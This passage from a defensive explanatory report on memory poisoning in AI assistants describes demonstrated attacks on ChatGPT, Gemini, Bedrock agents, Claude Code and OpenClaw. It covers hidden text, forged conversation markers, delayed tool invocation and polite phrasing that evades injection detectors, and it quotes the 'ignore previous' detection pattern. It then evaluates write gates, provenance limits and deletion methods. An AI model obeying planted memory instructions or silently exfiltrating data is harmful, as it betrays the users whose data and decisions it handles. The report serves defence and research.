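OpenAI has since changed both the models and the memory system, so the 2024 tests are mainly of historical interest, but researchers have continued to find vulnerabilities. The security company Tenable planted instructions in the comment sections of news sites and blogs. ChatGPT read web pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which Tenable found couldn't see the user's memories. But ChatGPT used SearchGPT's output to write its replies, so the separation was incomplete. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that an attacker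 could still plant memories that leaked personal data, and lists the flaw as unpatched.

In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the user shares a file whose instructions end up in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before it answers each question. Pulipaka and colleagues (2026) also planted false memories in tests on the public ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's fix for the image leak didn't end the wider problem of memory poisoning.

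### Gemini in 2025

Google defended against the simplest version of this attack by generally preventing Gemini from using sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted text. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this by making Gemini wait for the user's next message before using the tool.

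Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add an instruction to the summary to save certain facts about the user if he answered "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary ended by asking whether he would like to learn more. When he said yes, Gemini treated this as a request to save the facts, and recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It later repeated the false age when he asked.

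The user therefore had to ask for the summary and then reply. Gemini also displayed a notice with a link to the saved information, so an attentive user could have caught the change.

Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low but did not rule out a fix. He promised to update his post if anything changed, and had added nothing by February 2026. Google may have changed Gemini without telling him, so it isn't known whether this exact attack still works. In Pulipaka and colleagues' laboratory tests, assistants running on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro still saved most of the false memories.

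### Amazon Bedrock agents in 2025

Rehberger's attacks used the tool that saves individual memories. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead attacked the summary written at the end of a conversation. Dash and colleagues call this route compaction.

Unit 42 used Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, to make a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a model summarized the conversation, and the software included the summary in the instructions for later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

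In the demonstration, an attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link. The linked page contains invisible text with a forged marker that appears to end the conversation, followed by the attacker's instructions. A second forged marker then opens an invented conversation that repeats those instructions. The summarizing model takes the attacker's instructions as part of its own and copies them into the summary.

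The user sees nothing wrong because the text targets the summary rather than the reply. When the user returns days later to book a trip, the assistant books it and also sends the details to the attacker's server.

Unit 42 built this assistant itself and left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional protection, switched off. It says the attack isn't a flaw in Bedrock. Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by turning on the Guardrails policy for prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that this policy, together with a built-in check on user input, can stop the attack it demonstrated.

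### Later cases in 2026

Researchers at Cisco found a similar problem in Claude Code, which they named MemoryTrap. In the attack described in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a programmer downloads a project and asks Claude for help, and Claude suggests installing missing software packages. If the programmer approves, malicious content reaches Claude's memory and its hooks, which are scripts that can run in every session. The effects carry over to other projects and persist after a restart. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic closed the most powerful route Cisco had found by removing user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, the company-level instructions that the model gives the most weight.

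In April, Unit 42 reported a permissions problem in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. A starter tool created roles that let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*. An attacker who controlled one agent could alter the others' memories directly, without tricking them into saving anything. Amazon answered that nobody should use these automatically created roles in a live product.

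Clubic's *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude peuvent se mélanger les pinceaux* reports a July demonstration in which an email got an OpenClaw agent with inbox access to save a false memory. The agent gave no sign of this in its reply. OpenClaw objected to the setup because its documentation recommends that a separate reader without memory tools handle untrusted messages. The same month, Pal (2026) described GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories in agents, in *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*. The two reports may describe the same work.

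The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes one on "Tainted Memories", a vulnerability in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser.

### How far each case went

The table separates what researchers demonstrated from what happened to ordinary users. "No" means that the published accounts above report no such evidence.

| Case | Demonstration | Observed attempt on ordinary users | Confirmed stored memory | Confirmed harm |
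|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Rehberger | Yes | No | In his tests | No |
| ChatGPT, web comments (Tenable) | Yes | No | In tests | No |
| ChatGPT, shared file (Radware) | Yes | No | In tests | No |
| ChatGPT and Claude websites (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Yes | No | In tests | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, "Tainted Memories" | Vulnerability report | No | No | No |
| Gemini, Rehberger | Yes | No | In his test | No |
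| Bedrock travel assistant | Yes | No | In a test | No |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Yes, with an invented site | 50 prompts from 31 companies | In Microsoft's test only | No |
| Claude Code, MemoryTrap | Yes | No | In tests | No |
| Bedrock AgentCore | Permissions flaw | No | No | No |
| OpenClaw, email | Yes | No | In a test | No |
| GhostWriter | Yes | No | In tests | No |

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia also says that attackers aren't yet using the technique broadly and that most examples come from researchers.

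The empty last column is only weak evidence that nobody has suffered harm. If Ruth paid too much at a pharmacy her assistant recommended, she would probably blame the pharmacy or no one. Few people would check their assistant's memory, and even fewer would report what they found.

### What a MITRE or OWASP listing proves

MITRE ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, is the best-known shared catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks on AI. Its entry AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour by manipulating the text it works from, as MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* explains. A narrower entry under it, Memory (AML.T0080.000), covers changes that carry over into later chats. Microsoft's report sometimes uses the broader entry's number for "Memory Poisoning", which can confuse readers who look it up.

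ATLAS added both entries in September 2025, working with the security company Zenity. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the same release introduced three levels of evidence:

- **Feasible** means that an attack has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a staged attack or demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized** means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

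According to PromptRiskDB's *Memory*, an unofficial copy, the Memory entry was at the middle level in May 2026 and listed two case studies, both exercises. One was Rehberger's work on ChatGPT. In the other, researchers stole login tokens from desktop assistants, which would let an attacker pose as the user. The entry didn't include Microsoft's investigation.

"Demonstrated" is a reasonable rating even though Microsoft found real attempts. Microsoft describes the companies behind them as legitimate businesses, not threat actors, and didn't confirm that any attempt worked. The rating could soon change, since ATLAS now publishes updates every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

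OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as item ASI06 in its top ten for AI agents. OWASP (2025) presents the ten as the most critical risks for such systems, and more than 100 experts helped prepare the list. Builders can take the listing as good reason to test for memory poisoning, but it doesn't measure how often poisoning happens or prove that a particular product is vulnerable.

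Incident databases need the same caution, because they can include demonstrations, and counting these as attacks would overstate the danger. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), for example, describes Rehberger's demonstration, although its title suggests a crime.

### Signs an investigator can look for

A company that suspects poisoning can start as Microsoft recommends, by searching email, chat messages and web logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations" or "cite". Microsoft supplies searches for its own security product, including one that identifies users who clicked these links.

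Microsoft's searches can show that a link arrived or that someone opened it, but the investigator still has to check whether the assistant saved anything. Some of the links found will be harmless, such as a teacher's link containing an instruction to cite sources. The searches also go back at most 30 days. If Ruth's employer starts looking three months after she clicked, the record of the click may be gone while the memory is still in use.

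An investigator can next go through the memory store with the user, ask about any entries she doesn't recognise, and compare their dates with her chats and clicks. Entries that contain a company name, a rule about which sources to trust, or an instruction to do something in every conversation deserve particular attention. Assistants also save false records by mistake, as Khemani's did, so an unfamiliar entry isn't always the work of an attacker.

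A recommendation with no clear source is another sign. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain its choice and give references. This may expose a planted preference, but a model can also give a convincing reason that played no part in its answer. A better test is to ask the same question several times with memory on and several times in a temporary chat without memory. If the pharmacy appears only when memory is on, the investigator has good reason to look for a record that favours it.

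All of these checks can miss a careful attack. A link can use "keep in mind" instead of "remember", and a planted document doesn't need a special link. The saved record may also look ordinary. In Microsoft's test, the assistant filed the invented website under "Interests" as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. A user who had read a few articles on the site might believe this. Some products also don't show every memory, as Jarin and colleagues found with ChatGPT's memory page.

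The delay makes detection even harder. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written by one of the researchers involved, describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Some agents behaved normally for much of the interaction before going wrong. Checks of individual steps could miss attacks that changed an agent gradually or took effect only after a trigger. If the trigger is a request to fill a prescription, and Ruth first makes one in June, an investigator who tests her assistant in April may find nothing wrong.

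## Controlling what may be written and what a memory may do

A planted memory can go unnoticed for months, so builders can't rely on finding it afterwards. They can instead limit what gets into the store and what a stored record can cause the assistant to do. A write gate is a check that a proposed memory must pass before the software saves it.

Filters that check only a memory's wording are easy to evade. Rules based on where a memory came from have done better in tests, especially when they restrict the actions a memory can trigger as well as what can be stored. But these rules work only if the software records each source correctly, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulations.

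### From proposal to action

A builder can intervene at six points between someone proposing a memory and the assistant acting on it. One such memory is the false record, from the sinus article, that Ruth trusts a certain online pharmacy.

The builder first decides who may propose a write. The safest assistant saves something only when the user asks. Most products also let the assistant propose memories, which is more convenient but lets any text it reads influence the proposals. To guard against delayed attacks like Rehberger's on Gemini, the software can block the assistant's own proposals while an untrusted document is in the context window. The software must also distinguish what Ruth types from what a "Summarize with AI" link enters for her.

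Next, the builder can bar some sources altogether. Ruth doesn't need web pages to supply facts about her, so the gate could refuse any record about her that rests on one. Email is a harder case because barring it would keep out a clinic's letter about her allergy as well as whatever strangers send her.

If a memory needs the user's approval, the request should show its source along with its wording. In the middle of a chat about sinuses, "Save that you trust this pharmacy?" looks harmless. If the request adds "Source: the article you asked me to summarize", Ruth has a reason to refuse. (This approval is separate from legal consent to store the fact, though one screen could ask for both.)

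The software should save a label with each record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory units that carry their source, version, sensitivity and time, so that an engineer can audit a record, restrict access to it or restore an earlier version. The label belongs in a separate field that the model can't edit, because a model that rewrites a record may drop a label written in its text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, argues that a write should not take effect until a recorded authority and chain of sources permit it, a step that most memory systems leave implicit.

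The retriever can then use the label to leave out low-trust records or to pass them to the model with their source. Given the source, the assistant can tell Ruth that an article she read in March recommended the pharmacy, instead of telling her that she trusts it.

Finally, the builder lists the actions that no memory may authorise alone, such as making a payment, sharing a file or changing a password. Ruth can't undo these by deleting the memory, so the assistant should need a new instruction from her, however trustworthy the memory looks. For example, it shouldn't pay a pharmacy in September just because Ruth named it as her favourite in March.

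### Scoring what a memory says

Many gates estimate how far to trust a memory from its content. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, built such a gate for an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing short programs. The hospital's staff share its memory, and an attacker with an ordinary account tries to make it look up one patient under another patient's number. The defence has four steps:

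1. An input guard searches each question for suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous" and, when needed, asks a language model to look for subtler attacks. The system skips questions that seem high-risk.
2. An output guard checks the agent's program for dangerous operations and for relevance to the question. Failed checks lower a trust score between 0 and 1.
3. A sanitization step adjusts the score. It compares the agent's answer with the correct one and looks for wording such as "use patient Y instead". Only entries with a high enough score enter the store.
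4. At retrieval, the system lowers the scores of older entries, drops those below a threshold, and ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the question.

Trust scores fall with age because old information is more likely to be out of date or corrupted. Suppose trust falls by 10% a month and the threshold is 0.5. A record that starts at 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.48 after six months, so the retriever ignores it. The retriever would eventually ignore the planted pharmacy record too. But Ruth mentioned her penicillin allergy in March, so by September, when she asks about amoxicillin, the assistant would also have stopped using that record.

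The gate behaved very differently on two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the sanitization step rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, and none scored above 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the step rejected 69 of 151 candidates and gave the other 82 a perfect score of 1.0. Fifty-four of those 82 were poisoned, and a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

Newer models might judge better, but the test favoured the gate by letting it check the agent's answers against an answer key, which a personal assistant doesn't have. Each run also used one model as both agent and guard, so an attack that fooled the agent was likely to fool the guard too. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the gate filtered for confidence instead of security.

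An attacker can also evade a content check by changing the attack's tone. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote the same attacks in two styles and asked ChatGPT to check them for prompt injection. It caught 85% of the versions phrased as orders, but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests.

### Capping trust by source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, explains why better scoring may not solve this. Singh's memory system estimates a statement's reliability from how confidently the speaker words it. False statements phrased like "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" scored 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote both the statements and the scoring system, so the result doesn't prove that any product's gate would fail. But the objection is still sound, because an attacker who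 writes the text controls every signal the gate takes from it.

Singh's remedy is to let the source set an upper limit:

trust = min(provenance, content)

Here, provenance is a score for the channel the statement came through, and content is a score for its wording. The table gives invented examples with an action threshold of 0.5.

| Statement | Provenance | Content | Trust | May support an action? |
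|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page: "Patients confirm that this is the most trusted pharmacy" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Ruth: "My doctor told me to avoid penicillin" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Ruth: "I think nuts might disagree with me" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |

Averaging the two scores would give the web page 0.55, enough to pass. Taking the minimum keeps it at 0.2, however confident its wording. The third record shows why a builder needs a separate rule for using memories in answers. The assistant shouldn't reorder Ruth's groceries because of a vague remark about nuts, but it should mention the remark when she asks for a recipe.

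The limit also protects against repeated false statements. Singh simulated a store with four trusted statements of a fact, then added up to 50 false ones from a channel with a provenance of 0.2. The false value never won, whereas a system that went by the majority had switched to it by the time there were ten false statements.

Singh's system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If there are only two possible values, a statement with trust r multiplies the odds in favour of its value by

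r / (1 − r)

At a trust of 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so each repetition makes the false value less likely. At 0.5 it is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.55 it is about 1.22, and 50 repetitions multiply the odds by about 23,000. This outweighs four true statements with a trust of 0.9, which multiply the odds of the true value by 9⁴ = 6,561. The result matches the simulations, in which the protection held up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

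Under the formula, a true correction from a low-trust channel also counts as evidence against itself. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If Ruth's clinic emailed to say that tests had ruled out her penicillin allergy, an assistant with a strict limit on email would still list her as allergic.

These were synthetic tests in which Singh assigned every statement its correct source. A real assistant's software has to keep track of sources itself.

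### How a summary hides its source

An assistant can lose track of a source when it takes notes. When it reads the sinus article, the software can label the text "web page" and give it a provenance of 0.2. The assistant then writes a summary that includes "User trusts this pharmacy". If the software labels the summary by who wrote it, the source is now the assistant, with a provenance of perhaps 0.8. The sentence has a content score of 0.9, so its trust rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and it passes the threshold, even though nobody has confirmed the claim.

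*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and describes two other ways it can happen. A trusted tool can repeat an outsider's words, as when a calendar app returns the text of a stranger's invitation. An attacker can also plant a claim in several places so that it seems to have independent support.

Singh's limit fails against laundering, in which false statements pass through a trusted tool and take on its provenance. These statements succeeded every time. When Singh gave them the provenance of their original source instead, the success rate fell back to zero. Following a source through every tool and summary is called taint tracking. Singh considers it essential to the defence and the hardest part to build, and has not implemented it for a real system.

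### Origin-bound authority

Louck's design, TMA-NM, applies a source's limits to anything the assistant makes from it. A monitor, a program outside the model, labels each record with one of four origins and determines what that origin permits.

| Origin | What the record may do |
|---|---|
| The user | Support an action |
| A trusted tool | Support an action |
| The assistant's own notes | Inform answers |
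| Outside text | Authorise nothing |

The monitor determines a text's origin from the channel it arrived on and ignores any claims in the text about where it came from. When the assistant writes a note or a tool returns a result, the monitor labels it according to the least trusted material that went into it. The summary of the sinus article is therefore still labeled as outside text, even though the assistant wrote it.

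Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a transfer of data, the monitor makes the following checks:

1. It finds the value that matters for security, such as who will receive the money.
2. If no outside text led to that value, it allows the action.
3. If outside text did, it looks for at least two independent trusted sources that confirm the value, and allows the action if it finds them.
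4. Otherwise, it allows the action only if the user newly approves it.

An approval covers one action with one value and amount, and works only once. If Ruth approves a £20 payment to her dentist, an attacker can't use that approval to pay someone else. Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to different organizations and draw on different data. Louck's example is a company's internal register and a confirmation from its bank. Ten web pages that repeat each other can't substitute for one trusted source.

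The published rules don't settle whether an assistant's note based entirely on Ruth's own words can support an action. The table limits the assistant's notes to informing answers, but the second check stops only values that come from outside text, so a builder would have to decide.

The design also does little to protect answers. Ruth's assistant could still recommend the pharmacy, although it should name the article as its source. It would need her approval to order anything there based on the article.

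Louck compared the design with other kinds of defence on eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each record derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

The design also allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. The user had to confirm legitimate actions supported only by outside text.

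Louck built the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences, and every record had its correct origin. Under those conditions, a rule that stops outside text from authorising actions can hardly fail, so the zeros are not very surprising. A test with the memory system Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, is more informative. Without a defence, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 50% of 96 runs, and with the design it never did. The origins survived Mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own log.

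Louck also tried six thresholds on three models to check whether the content scorer's threshold was the problem. The scorer could stop every laundered attack only by blocking every legitimate action too. When it let all legitimate actions through, it also let through at least 25.9% of the attacks.

### What the machine-checked guarantees cover

Louck supports the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small formal model can reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two trusted sources to confirm a value. All 3,270 reachable states satisfied the rule that outside text can't cause a consequential action without those two confirmations or a new approval from the user. When Louck changed the model so that it evaluated records by their content, or didn't record their origin at the time of writing, the checker found a sequence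 of steps that broke the rule.

A real memory store has far more than three slots. To extend the result, Louck used the checker to confirm that no single step can take the small model from a state that meets the safety conditions to one that doesn't. Louck then argued by hand that the steps work the same way with any number of slots or sessions. There is not yet a computer-checked proof for systems of every size.

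The guarantees also require several things to be true of the software around the model:

- The monitor gives every record its correct origin.
- The trusted sources are honest and independent.
- Nobody but the user can give the user's approval.
- The monitor can tell which records led to the value in an action.

The "Summarize with AI" links would break the first assumption if the monitor labelled everything in the message box as Ruth's words. *Always-On Agents* raises the same concern about designs that control writes but depend on the record of sources being reliable.

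Louck tested what happens when the second assumption fails. One compromised source couldn't get the attacker's action approved, but two independent ones did in 67% of attempts. Requiring a third source reduced that rate to zero. Louck recommends two sources for routine actions that the user can reverse, more for large payments or changes to permissions, and the user's own approval for the most serious actions.

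The last assumption is hard to meet in an ordinary product. A payment request shows the account number, but not which of ten retrieved records it came from. An assistant could also assemble the number from fragments in several records. Louck leaves reliable tracking of such cases to future work.

### AM-Sentry on five memory systems

AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, who also devised the GhostWriter attack, works with existing memory systems. It checks each proposed memory before the system saves it. Torres and colleagues tried three policies:

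- The loosest asks a language model whether the memory will be useful, yes or no.
- The middle policy has the model score the memory's origin, reliability, type and usefulness, and a fixed formula makes the decision.
- The strictest has the model score seven items, including potential for harm, sensitivity, source and conflicts with other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first.

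A model can optionally screen each retrieved memory before the agent sees it. It removes memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

The middle policy shows how a formula can include the source and still mostly ignore it. It rejects a memory if

type × (1 − origin) ≥ 0.6

An instruction has a type score of 1.0, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email gets 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. A plain fact gets 0 whoever sent it. A new address for a colleague gets 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 and passes this test, although one of the GhostWriter attacks is an email with that kind of false claim. The policy also requires a memory to seem useful, but a convincing false address would meet that requirement.

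Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and four models, in a simulated office with email and a calendar. Without a defence, the systems saved about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% of attacks changed the agent's later behaviour. The middle policy helped only a little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the systems still saved 70% to 84% of the planted content.

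The strictest policy cut the average to 15% on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, the systems still saved 77%. Adding the retrieval screen brought the share of attacks that changed behaviour below 12% on the first three models and to about 20% on Llama. The comparison with the original 60% is approximate, because that figure may count only memories that the agent retrieved.

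The agents lost little usefulness. On A-Mem, the strictest policy and the retrieval screen reduced the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents chose the right tool about as often as before.

But the attackers didn't know about AM-Sentry, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. Someone who knew the seven items could write an email to score well on them. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise found that some defences reduced how often false memories were written but did not work reliably across models or against attackers who adapted to them.

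### What the checks cost without an attack

A gate examines all of a user's memories, and almost all of them will be harmless. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences when there is no attack, so it provides no evidence about how well they stop attacks.

Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public test of conversational memory, and asked 255 questions about them. The sanitizer searches each turn for eight patterns common in prompt injection. The provenance check blocks anything that didn't come from the user. The anomaly detector uses a language model to check whether a turn looks suspicious, and the reranker uses it to assess whether to trust each retrieved memory. Bhowmik ran each setup three times.

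| Defence | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Extra tokens | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | +0.7 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Anomaly detector | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the study could have missed a drop of a point or two. The apparent gain of 4.7 points is probably not a benefit. When the detector blocked a turn, it changed which memories the system extracted from later turns, and even defences that never blocked anything shifted the score on one conversation by up to 9 points.

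The provenance check appears to have no drawbacks because it couldn't block anything. The conversations don't record where a turn came from, so the check treated every turn as the user's. In a product that reads email and web pages, the check could block useful material, as Singh's strict limit did. *Always-On Agents* also notes that no benchmark yet measures the storage and delay involved in keeping the evidence behind each memory.

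Most of the reranker's mistakes also did not show up in accuracy. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, a reviewer found that the content justified withholding only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. The reranker judged each memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from, and it could repeat a mistake each time that memory came up. A user may tolerate this for a minor fact such as the name of a film, but not for a drug allergy.

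An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the reranker. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions. A builder testing a gate should therefore keep everything else the same.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate gate blocks mostly legitimate memories if attacks are rare. Suppose Ruth's assistant proposes 200 memories a month, of which 0.1% are poisoned. The gate catches 95% of the poisoned ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. All these figures are invented. Each month, the gate stops

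200 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.19 poisoned memories

and

200 × 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 10 legitimate ones.

The gate blocks about one poisoned memory every five months and about 53 legitimate ones in that time, so about 98% of the memories it blocks are legitimate.

The builder can delete the blocked memories automatically, or quarantine them so that the assistant can't use them until Ruth has reviewed them. The builder can also drop the gate and ask her to approve every write. Suppose that Ruth reviews a short quarantine list carefully and rejects 80% of the poisoned memories and 10% of the legitimate ones. If she had to approve all 200 writes, she would click through most of them and reject 30% of the poisoned memories and 1% of the legitimate ones.

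| Method | Decisions for Ruth each month | Poisoned memories saved each month | Legitimate memories lost each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Automatic blocking | 0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Quarantine | 10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Approval of every write | 200 | 0.14 | 2 |

Automatic blocking lets in the fewest poisoned memories, about one every eight years, but Ruth loses 120 legitimate ones a year and may never know which. Quarantine lets in about one every 21 months and saves most of the legitimate ones. Asking Ruth to approve every memory takes the most effort, yet on these assumptions it stops less than a third of the attacks. Automatic blocking makes sense when losing a memory matters little, as with a brand preference taken from a web page.

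The builder can improve these figures by using the gate only on memories that are likely to carry attacks. Suppose 20 of the 200 proposed memories draw on outside text, and all the poisoned ones are among them. If the gate checks only those 20, it still stops 0.19 poisoned memories a month but wrongly blocks one legitimate memory instead of ten. Ruth would then have about one quarantined memory to review each month. A gate that checked all 200 would need a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5% to get the same result. This improvement depends on correct source labels, because the gate would never check a planted command that the software had labelled as Ruth's own words.

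### A write policy by source

The policy below combines source labels, quarantine and limits on actions. "Hold" means to keep a memory in quarantine until the user approves it. Consequential actions, such as paying, sending messages or files, deleting data and changing permissions, always need the user's approval of the exact action, whatever the source of the memory. The last column therefore covers only routine actions that the user can easily reverse, such as adding a reminder. Health facts and other sensitive information also need the appropriate consent, even if the source is trustworthy.

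| Source of the memory | Save it? | Use it in answers? | Let it support routine actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the user typed | Yes, with a notice | Yes | Yes |
| Text that a link entered in the message box | Hold | Only after approval | Only after approval |
| The assistant's inference about the user | Hold | After approval, marked as an inference | No |
| A trusted tool that used only trusted inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
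| An email or file from someone the user knows | Hold | After approval, with the source named | Only if the user or two independent trusted sources confirm it |
| A web page, or a message from a stranger | Never as a fact about the user; otherwise only at the user's request | Only with the source named | No |
| A summary of several sources | Follow the rule for the least trusted source | Follow the same rule | Follow the same rule |
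| A procedure the agent wrote after a task | Hold until the user has checked the steps | Yes, after approval | Only the steps the user checked |
| Memories imported from another assistant | Hold | After approval, marked as imported | No, unless the user restates the fact |

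## Deleting a memory and repairing a contaminated store

Even a good write gate lets some false memories through, and users may also want to delete true ones. Deleting the entry on the settings page often isn't enough, because the assistant may have copied the information into summaries and other records, and the original chat may still contain it. Full removal has to cover both the source and everything the assistant derived from it. Researchers have built prototypes that do this, but the repairs don't always last.

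### What a ChatGPT user has to delete

Suppose Ruth no longer wants ChatGPT to know that she takes lithium. If she deletes the chat in which she mentioned it, any memory ChatGPT saved from that chat stays. OpenAI warned users about this in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the post that introduced the feature. If she deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT can still draw on the fact from the chat later.

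The table combines OpenAI's current help page on memory with OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| What Ruth does | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | A saved memory made from it, and files saved separately |
| Deletes the saved memory | Mentions in chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The original source |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | Past chats |
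| Turns off "Reference chat history" | The chats and saved memories, and for up to 30 days what ChatGPT learned from the chats |
| Disconnects an app | Chats that already used the app's content |

OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted memories for safety and debugging. To remove a fact completely, a user has to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, saved files, and connected apps. If OpenAI has trained a model on a chat containing the fact, none of these steps changes the model's weights.

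ChatGPT can draw on old chats again when memory is turned back on, so a source that Ruth misses can bring the memory back. She should therefore delete the sources first and then check the memories.

### Copies that a user can't see

Developers who build their own assistants often use ready-made memory software such as Mem0, which Yang and colleagues included in their poisoning tests. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read the code of Mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete function saves the old text in a history table. Mem0 also keeps raw messages in a second, unencrypted database. The history helps undo mistakes, but a developer who promises deletion has to clear it too.

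Databases can retain deleted memories. When software deletes a row, the text often stays in the file until new data overwrites it. A search index may mark an embedding as deleted without removing it, and backups may still contain the memory.

To find out how much survives deletion, Ameur and colleagues inserted 35 secrets, such as a new door code, into long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. A small language model summarized the conversations and extracted facts from them. The researchers then deleted the 35 messages and searched the files as a thief with all the storage and the current encryption keys could.

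All 35 secrets remained recoverable after ordinary deletion. Encrypting each record with its own key and destroying the keys to the 35 messages made those messages unreadable, but 22 of the secrets still leaked through memories the model had written from the messages. In 14 cases the memory contained the exact code or name, and in the other eight it revealed at least the subject. With a larger model and twice as many conversations, 67 of 71 secrets leaked this way.

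Ameur and colleagues' own system, LinEra, computes the key for each memory partly from the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Destroying the key to one message makes every memory derived from it unreadable, even in a backup, and nobody has to find the copies first. No secrets leaked in any of the tests. The method doesn't protect a secret that the user repeated in another message, or a copy that left the system before the deletion.

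LinEra also erases memories that have nothing to do with the secret, because it counts everything the model read as a source. If the user deletes 1% of messages at random, a memory written from four messages has about a 4% chance of being lost, and one that traces back to 180 messages has about an 84% chance. In the test with the larger model, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarized whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. The session summaries' score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8, although rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored it. Builders who expect users to delete messages should have the model write memories from short stretches of conversation.

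*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, published in April 2026 and expanded in November, lists more places where a deleted fact can survive, including audit records, stores shared with other agents, the plan for a task in progress, and lessons or skills the agent has written for itself. In a study it cites by Shang and colleagues, removing an agent's harmful skills recovered little of its lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

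According to the survey, a failed search also doesn't prove that a record was deleted. Someone with direct access to the store may still be able to read a record that the retriever no longer finds. The AfterDeleteBench benchmark therefore compares an agent that saw a secret and then deleted it with one that never saw it. Any difference in what the two reveal comes from the earlier exposure rather than guessing.

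### A procedure for repairing a poisoned store

With a poisoned store, an investigator needs to learn what the false record did before erasing it. The repair has six steps:

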